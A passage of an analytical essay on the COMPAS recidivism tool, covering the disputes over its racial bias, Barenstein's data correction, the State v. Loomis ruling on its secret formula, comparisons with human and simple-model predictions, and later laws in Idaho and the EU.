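Rudin, Wang and Coker of Duke University argued in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) that ProPublica had mistaken an effect of age for an effect of race. Younger people get higher scores, and the median age at assessment in Broward was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. The researchers tested a rule that uses only age, predicting a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. These gaps are about half the size of those ProPublica found in COMPAS.

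Rudin and colleagues then tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. According to Northpointe's documentation, the software adds up weighted values for age, age at first arrest and several subscales, such as criminal involvement, and converts this raw score to a scale of 1 to 10. They looked at people with no earlier criminal record, who should have the lowest possible raw score for their age. If the documentation were right, these scores would fall in a straight line as age rises, but they fell by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

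The researchers subtracted this curve from everyone's raw score and tested whether race helped predict the remainder. It helped only slightly with each of the four methods they tried. In the linear model, for example, adding race lowered the typical error from 0.572 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and that ProPublica's regression was invalid because it assumed a linear effect of age.

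But ProPublica avoided that assumption by sorting defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), and Rudin and colleagues used the same bands when they replicated the regression. A milder version of their objection may still hold because the middle band is wide. If the Black defendants in it were younger than the white ones, some of the effect of age would appear in the model as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues acknowledged that a more flexible age term could reduce the problem, but they thought this missed the larger point about secret formulas.

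Their prediction test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a factor can shift a whole group's scores without much improving predictions for individuals. About half the defendants were Black. By a rough calculation, the improvement in the linear model is what we would see if Black defendants' raw scores averaged 0.2 points higher than those of other defendants with the same record. For a young adult, being almost four years younger would raise the score by the same amount. When Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression on 5,759 people with a full two years of follow-up, the coefficient for Black defendants was 0.521, slightly larger than in the original.

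The adjusted gap therefore does exist in the data. Finer differences in age and the missing answers about work and schooling could explain part of it, and neither analysis can separate these explanations from bias.

### The error in the two-year file

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Matias Barenstein, a Federal Trade Commission economist working independently of the agency, reported an error in how ProPublica built its main file. ProPublica's criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped the people scored after that date who had no new arrest but kept those who had one. The file of 7,214 people therefore included 998 who should have been excluded, all of whom had a new arrest.

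Without them, the base rate for all defendants falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The figures by race change as follows:

| Rate | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

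The correction doesn't change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people with no new arrest and it removes none of them. It barely changes the false negative rates, because COMPAS had rated 62 percent of the 998 people removed as higher risk, compared with 63 percent of the other people who had a new arrest.

The correction leaves ProPublica's main finding intact but considerably changes the predictive values that Northpointe preferred. The difference in PPV between the groups grows from four points to six, so predictive parity holds less closely than Northpointe reported. But PPV is still higher for Black defendants, so the corrected data show no sign that the ratings overstated their risk of arrest.

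ProPublica also overstated how often the tool's higher-risk predictions came true. It reported 61 percent, but the corrected figure is 52 percent. That is 16 points above the corrected base rate, the same margin as before, so the ratings were about as informative as they had seemed.

Barenstein points out that Northpointe reused ProPublica's data without noticing the error, as did Flores and colleagues. The error does not affect the coefficient of 0.521 that Rudin and colleagues found, because they left out everyone with less than two years of follow-up.

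### Arrests and crimes

Northpointe's guide says that the recidivism score is meant to predict a new offense, but both sides tested it against arrests and charges. Downey, in *Predicting Crime*, an online lesson that uses the ProPublica data, warns that committing another crime is very different from being charged with one. The difference matters for measuring racial bias if police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, for instance by patrolling Black neighborhoods more heavily.

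Consider two invented counties:

| County and group | Share who commit a new crime | Chance of arrest for those who do | Share with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| County A, Black defendants | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| County A, white defendants | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| County B, Black defendants | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| County B, white defendants | 40% | 50% | 20% |

Two counties could produce identical files of scores and arrests even if the racial difference in arrests had a different cause in each. In County A, Black and white defendants reoffend equally often, and the police cause the whole difference. In County B, the police treat everyone alike, and the difference comes from offending. Every false positive rate, PPV, calibration curve and AUC would be the same for both counties, so no fairness measure calculated from such a file can show which kind of county it came from. That would take outside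 evidence, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they have committed or suffered.

Calibration can be especially misleading in a place like County A. Suppose that 30 percent of the people with a certain score are arrested again, whatever their race. If the police catch 75 percent of Black offenders and 50 percent of white offenders, then 40 percent of the Black defendants with that score committed a new crime, compared with 60 percent of the white defendants. The score predicts arrests equally well for both groups, but it overstates the danger posed by Black defendants relative to white defendants.

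Error rates have the same weakness, because a person who reoffends without getting caught counts as someone who did not reoffend. If police arrest an innocent person, a mistaken higher-risk rating for that person counts as correct. Zehlike and colleagues point out that fairness measures can perpetuate bias if the recorded outcomes are skewed against a group. This objection applies to both ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures, and no one can tell from the Broward file how large the distortion is.

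### A causal test, and a claim that fairness is free

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, make the distortion of arrest data central to their argument. They first estimated the effect of race on the score in three ways. One method gives more weight to people whose characteristics are underrepresented in their group, to make the Black and non-Black groups comparable. Another matches similar people and discards the rest. The third, a causal forest, repeatedly splits the data into sets of similar people and compares the groups within each set. They found that Black defendants' scores were on average 12 to 19 percent higher than those of otherwise similar non-Black defendants. Khademi and Honavar (2019) had already reported strong evidence of racial bias from a causal analysis of the COMPAS data.

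Although these methods are called causal, they can balance the groups only on characteristics in the data, so they do not solve the problem of missing information. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they controlled for socioeconomic status. But when Rudin and colleagues combined ProPublica's file with county court records, they could reconstruct none of the 12 items on school and work or the 10 on substance abuse that are used to calculate the score.

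The article also reports that Hispanic defendants had scores 5 to 9 percent higher than comparable people, which is hard to reconcile with earlier work. In ProPublica's regression, Hispanic defendants were less likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher-risk rating, and Rudin and colleagues found the same in their replication.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that models such as COMPAS amplify the bias in their data. In the file, Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as other defendants to have a score of 6 or more. The researchers trained their own logistic regression on the file, and in its predictions that figure rose to 2.66. They inferred that COMPAS probably amplifies bias by at least as much.

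This conclusion does not follow, because the file they call COMPAS's training data contains scores that the finished software had already given people in 2013 and 2014. The first figure therefore describes what COMPAS produced, and the second describes a new model trained on its results. Neither is evidence about the data Northpointe used to build the tool.

The experiment does illustrate a hazard of training one model on another's ratings. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another have high ratings, and group membership is the only useful information the new model has. It will match the most ratings if it rates everyone in the first group high and everyone in the second group low.

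Their last claim is that fairness need not cost accuracy. They adjusted their model until it rated nearly equal shares of Black and other defendants as high risk. Measured against the outcome the model was trained to predict, its accuracy fell by 31 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for the rest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai deny that this is a true cost, because that outcome is itself biased. They also checked the predictions against new arrests, using a file with Barenstein's correction:

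| Errors | Black, before | Black, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| False positives | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |
| Total | 170 | 252 | 151 | 172 |

The article's account of these errors is confusing because it says the adjusted model flags fewer Black defendants but reports many more false positives among them. Even if the article has the two error labels reversed, total errors rose by 32 percent, from 321 to 424.

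Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that errors in predicting arrests may make fairness look more harmful than it is. The same caution applies to Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimates of how much violent crime fairer rules would add. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai would need data on crime to show that the adjusted model predicts it as well, and they note that no reliable data exist on who commits it. Equal shares of high-risk ratings would be a sensible correction in County A, where the two groups reoffend equally often, but would introduce a new error in County B.

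### The file as a standard test set

ProPublica put its data and code online, where other researchers could check the analysis. In 2019, Barenstein described the file as perhaps the most widely used dataset in algorithmic fairness. Researchers who propose a new method usually test it on the data that earlier papers used, to compare results, so each paper that uses the file gives later researchers another reason to use it.

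Bao, Zhou and colleagues object in *It's COMPASlicated* that many of these papers use the data to demonstrate good performance without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, criminal justice data come from noisy measurements, individual judgments and local circumstances, and a researcher who ignores this may reinforce other people's value judgments about what the data should show. In a 2022 survey of more than two hundred fairness datasets, Fabris and colleagues also questioned whether COMPAS and two other popular datasets are suitable general-purpose benchmarks.

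Researchers still use the file. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses it to study whether race, sex and age directly affect the COMPAS score. The only other variables it uses are prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the file to build a new predictor of recidivism, and reports a recidivism rate of 47 percent among Black and white defendants. That rate matches ProPublica's uncorrected data. Barenstein's correction would lower it to about 38 percent.

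The 2026 study also involves the kind of value judgment that worries Bao and colleagues. Under its fairness rule, race may not affect the prediction directly but may affect it through prior offenses and the current charge. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model could satisfy this rule and still predict higher risk for them because their records are longer.

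## Should courts use a secret score, and what does it add to their decisions?

In July 2016, seven weeks after *Machine Bias* appeared, Wisconsin's highest court ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing even though Northpointe keeps the formula secret. The case for accepting this secrecy is weak because simple published models predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS. It is less clear whether the scores improve judges' decisions, partly because judges respond to them in different ways.

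### State v. Loomis

The case began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in February 2013. Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car and charged him with five crimes, including recklessly endangering safety and illegal possession of a firearm. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the other three charges were dismissed but "read in", so the judge could still consider them.

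The corrections department then prepared a report on Loomis and attached his COMPAS scores, which were high for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report warned against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor cited them as sentencing factors anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two consecutive sentences came to eleven years, with six in confinement and five under supervision after release.

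Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his three arguments without a dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Loomis's main complaint was that secrecy prevented him from checking whether his scores were accurate. The justices answered that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his criminal record. He could correct those answers, they said, or argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong. This meets only part of the complaint, because Loomis still could not check how the software used the answers to calculate his scores.

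He also argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence, whereas COMPAS describes groups. The corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence, even with no violent offense on record. The justices agreed that a sentence determined by the score could raise due process problems, but they thought a score considered alongside other evidence could help a judge fit the sentence to the person.

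Loomis's last argument concerned gender. Because COMPAS's method was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it used gender. Loomis contended that the software counted gender as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each person with others of the same gender. The justices did not settle this dispute, but they held that taking gender into account makes the predictions more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender. He had not brought an equal protection claim, so they did not rule on one.

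The ruling restricts how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may a score be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Within these limits, scores may help a judge divert low-risk people from prison or set the terms of supervision. Any presentence report that includes COMPAS scores must list the limits and give five warnings:

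- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores rate minority offenders as higher risk disproportionately often.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs regular monitoring and updating.
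- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warning about minorities drew partly on ProPublica's analysis, which the justices cited while noting that Northpointe disputed it.

Two justices joined the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She said the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS works and had received few answers. Yet the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining it, even though, she wrote, "the court needed all the help it could get."

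The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017. The refusal left the Wisconsin ruling in place but did not endorse its reasoning.

### Can warnings make up for a hidden formula?

Some of the warnings are useful even if the judge cannot see the formula. A judge who learns that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin has a reason to give the score less weight. The warning about minority offenders is harder to act on, because the judge cannot tell from it whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much.

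In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker quote the law professor Brandon Garrett's observation that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defense does. They add that a judge may want to give credit for something the score leaves out, such as a new drug treatment program. Without knowing how much age or criminal history contributed to the score, the judge cannot tell how large an adjustment to make.

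Secrecy also makes it easy for a judge to count the same fact twice. The judge in Loomis's case later said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his own view of the defendant's record and offenses. But according to Northpointe's guide, the risk scores depend largely on criminal history, so the score did not independently confirm his view.

The limits are also hard to enforce. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether someone can be supervised in the community, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison them. For Loomis, these were nearly the same decision, since ruling out probation meant prison. The justices concluded that the score had carried little or no weight, largely because the judge said afterward that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. Loomis's lawyer noted in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2015) that the Court of Appeals had found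 the judge did rely on COMPAS. A defendant can hardly disprove a judge's account of his own reasoning. Abrahamson's proposal would give appeals courts more to review, but a judge still could not explain weights that the company had not disclosed.

### The case for simpler, open models

In the paper that questioned ProPublica's treatment of age, Rudin and colleagues argue that transparency matters more than the choice between fairness measures and is easier to achieve. They found Broward defendants whose violence scores looked far too low. One, whom they call Brandon Jackel, had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery and battery on a police officer, but received a 1, the lowest possible score. They list 17 such defendants, all with scores of 4 or below.

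According to Northpointe's documentation, only age and age at first arrest can lower the score. Rudin and colleagues therefore think it should be impossible for someone with a long criminal record to get a very low score unless data was entered wrongly or left out. Their examples of such scores are a reason for an audit but not proof of error, because the researchers could not see the formula or all the questionnaire answers. They also chose striking cases, so the examples do not show how often such scores occur.

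Data-entry mistakes are a plausible cause. Rudin and colleagues point out that if staff enter even 1 percent of answers wrongly, a form with more than 100 questions will often contain a mistake. At that rate, if errors are independent, about 75 percent of 137-question forms would have at least one. But Rudin and colleagues count at most 26 questions used in the violence score, and about 23 percent of forms would have an error among those.

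Glenn Rodríguez's case shows why people need to see how their score is calculated, not only their own answers. He was denied parole and only later noticed an error on his COMPAS form. Because he could not see how the software used the answer, he could not show that the error had changed his score. An open formula would have let him recalculate it. But openness does not prevent mistakes. Rudin and colleagues also describe a California defendant who was released before trial after someone mistyped his criminal history into a much simpler scoring system, and who then killed a bystander.

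Their preferred alternative is a model short enough for a judge to work through by hand. One example predicts a new arrest if any of these conditions holds:

- The defendant is a man aged 19 or 20.
- The defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offenses.
- The defendant has more than three prior offenses.

Rudin and colleagues do not recommend this particular rule, but anyone can see what it does and object to it. They cite several studies, some using the Broward data, in which simple models predicted recidivism as accurately as complicated ones.

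Northpointe's researchers Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied that every agency using the tools has full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. They said the formula in the practitioner's guide, which Rudin and colleagues had tested, was an informal description. Rudin and colleagues answered that an agency's access does not help the person being scored, and that readers could reasonably take a published equation literally. They welcomed the company's efforts to make its model public under a patent, which would protect it from copying without keeping it secret.

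The best argument for trade secrecy is that companies will not pay to develop a tool that competitors can copy. Rudin and colleagues accept that COMPAS took years of work, but say that academics can produce equally accurate models at no cost to the courts. If so, courts gain little from keeping the risk score secret. The questions about a person's needs may still help with planning treatment.

### Untrained people against the software

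Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested the value of COMPAS in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They recruited 400 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 of the study's 1,000 Broward defendants and predicted which ones would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge, and adult and juvenile record, but not race.

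Individual participants were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. When Dressel and Farid pooled the 20 answers about each defendant and took the majority view, accuracy rose to 67 percent. A statistical model that used only age and number of prior convictions also reached 67 percent. The errors of the pooled participants and COMPAS had a similar racial pattern:

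| Rate | Pooled participants | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 37% | 40% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 27% | 25% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 29% | 31% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 40% | 48% |

A separate group of 400 people who were told each defendant's race did about as well and produced similar gaps in error rates. Unequal error rates can therefore arise even when predictors do not know anyone's race, as one would expect mathematically when base rates differ.

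The company objected that the two-variable model had probably been built and tested on the same data, which can make a model look better than it is. This objection is weak because Dressel and Farid tested the model on defendants they had held back, and a model with only two variables is unlikely to fit chance patterns in data on 7,000 people. Unlike COMPAS, the model did have the advantage of being trained on Broward defendants. But in her *Loomis* concurrence, Abrahamson had already cited a 2014 study by Zhang and colleagues in which a model using four basic facts, including age and prior arrests, performed as well as COMPAS.

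equivant also argued that the result confirmed the quality of COMPAS, because its AUC matched the 0.70 that the field increasingly accepts as a standard. A tool can meet that standard and still add nothing to a cheaper method that does equally well.

Researchers who study risk assessment had a different objection. Dressel said in Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* that she and Farid could not find any research proving that these tools were better than people. In September 2018, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues replied in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that studies going back to the 1920s had found that such tools were better. They added that COMPAS had beaten the individual participants by a statistically significant margin, though they conceded in their title that it only equaled a group of 20.

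They mainly criticized the experiment for making the task unusually easy. Participants saw a few facts, nearly all of them good predictors, while a judge must sort through information about family, health, work and the victim. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, whereas judges rarely find out how their predictions turned out. And participants earned a $5 bonus if their accuracy exceeded 65 percent.

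Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 new participants. They told some participants after each answer whether it was right and gave others no feedback. They also compared predictions of any new arrest with predictions of arrest for a violent crime, which is much rarer. Lin and colleagues built the statistical model in the table from the same facts the participants saw.

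| Prediction | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| New arrest for violence (base rate 11%) | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

The first row largely reproduces Dressel and Farid's result. In the second row, people without feedback did badly because they greatly overestimated the risk, although the researchers had told them the base rate. COMPAS's 89 percent accuracy is the same as someone would get by predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence.

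A fairer test is how well people and tools rank defendants by risk. To test this, Lin and colleagues used records from two other states that scored people with the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, a later version of the Canadian tool that Brennan had wanted to improve on. Some participants also saw ten more facts, on topics such as work and drug use. In one state, the half of the group that these participants thought riskiest included 58 percent of the people who later returned to prison, barely better than chance. The half that the tool ranked riskiest included 74 percent, and the half that the researchers' own model ranked riskiest included 80 percent.

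This is good evidence that a statistical tool can help people who work with a lot of information and no feedback, as judges usually do. But the participants were not judges, and the comparison with extra information did not involve COMPAS. In the Broward data, a simple model did at least as well as COMPAS on both predictions. The study therefore supports using some kind of risk score but gives no reason to prefer a secret one.

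Holsinger and colleagues add that, besides making predictions, tools like COMPAS track problems that can change, such as drug use and unemployment, and that probation officers who address these problems can reduce reoffending. That is a reason to assess needs when planning supervision, but such an assessment does not require a secret formula or justify a longer sentence.

### What happens when judges see the scores

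Even an accurate score affects a defendant only if officials act on it. Judge John Hurley, who handled most pretrial release hearings in Broward County, told ProPublica that the scores had helped him when he was new to the job, but that with more experience he preferred his own judgment and had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than ten thousand court records from across Broward County, before and after it adopted COMPAS, to see whether judges sentenced people to confinement. People with low scores were much less likely to be confined than comparable people had been before, and people with high scores were much more likely. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the racial gap grew.

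Confinement rates can fall for both Black and white defendants while the gap between them widens. In a hypothetical example, if the rate fell from 40 to 32 percent for Black defendants and from 30 to 20 percent for white defendants, the gap would grow from 10 to 12 percentage points. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to reducing total confinement and how much to equality.

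A before-and-after comparison alone cannot show that COMPAS caused the change. Broward's jails were already crowded, and judges may have been trying to confine fewer people anyway. That general trend would not easily explain why confinement rose for people with high scores. But nobody had a score in the earlier period, so the researchers had to use court records to find comparable people. If those records omit factors that affect the score and that judges could already see, such as unemployment, some high-scoring people would have received harsher sentences even without COMPAS. A similar county that did not adopt the tool would be a better comparison.

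In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are a poor guide to what happens to people. He cites research on an effect that an analysis of the scores alone would have missed. After Kentucky introduced risk assessment, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. The study attributed this to judges in mostly white rural counties, who relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed cities did, rather than to the tool being more biased than judges' own decisions.

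The same problem limits what we can learn from simulations. Narayanan recounts a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and a different group of colleagues estimated that following an algorithm's predictions could cut jailing by up to 42 percent with no increase in crime. Judges who ignore the predictions, or follow them only for some defendants, will not achieve that result.

Narayanan also asks whether COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. One can object to jailing people for crimes they might commit, whatever their race. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson surveyed people about whether they would rather spend time in jail or be the victim of a crime. They concluded from the answers that even a short detention does so much harm that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it.

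Narayanan is right that fair statistics do not guarantee fair treatment, but the statistics still matter. Bahl and colleagues attribute the wider gap in confinement to the difference in scores between Black and white defendants. If that is correct, the distribution of scores affected what happened to defendants once judges began to use the scores.

### Later law and present use

The clearest legal legacy of COMPAS is the limits and warnings in *Loomis*, which governs sentencing in Wisconsin. An Idaho statute on pretrial risk assessment, which took effect in July 2019, goes further on secrecy. It lets the public inspect the data and records used to build or validate such tools, and gives defendants the right to review how their own scores were calculated. It also bars developers from claiming trade secrecy to withhold those materials in court. A defendant in Rodríguez's position would have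 a much better chance of proving an error under this law, but it covers bail decisions, not parole or sentencing.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Whether the ban would cover a tool like COMPAS, which also uses criminal records, depends on how courts interpret "solely". The Act classes some other tools for predicting reoffending as high-risk and sets requirements for them that take effect later. Narayanan thinks it remains to be seen whether these requirements will work or merely produce paperwork. Neither the Idaho statute nor the Act names COMPAS.

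As of 2026, the Bernalillo County jail in New Mexico still uses COMPAS. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* describes how risk assessment can help a jail assign housing, choose programs and direct security staff. These uses are closer to the tool's original purpose than its use in sentencing Eric Loomis.
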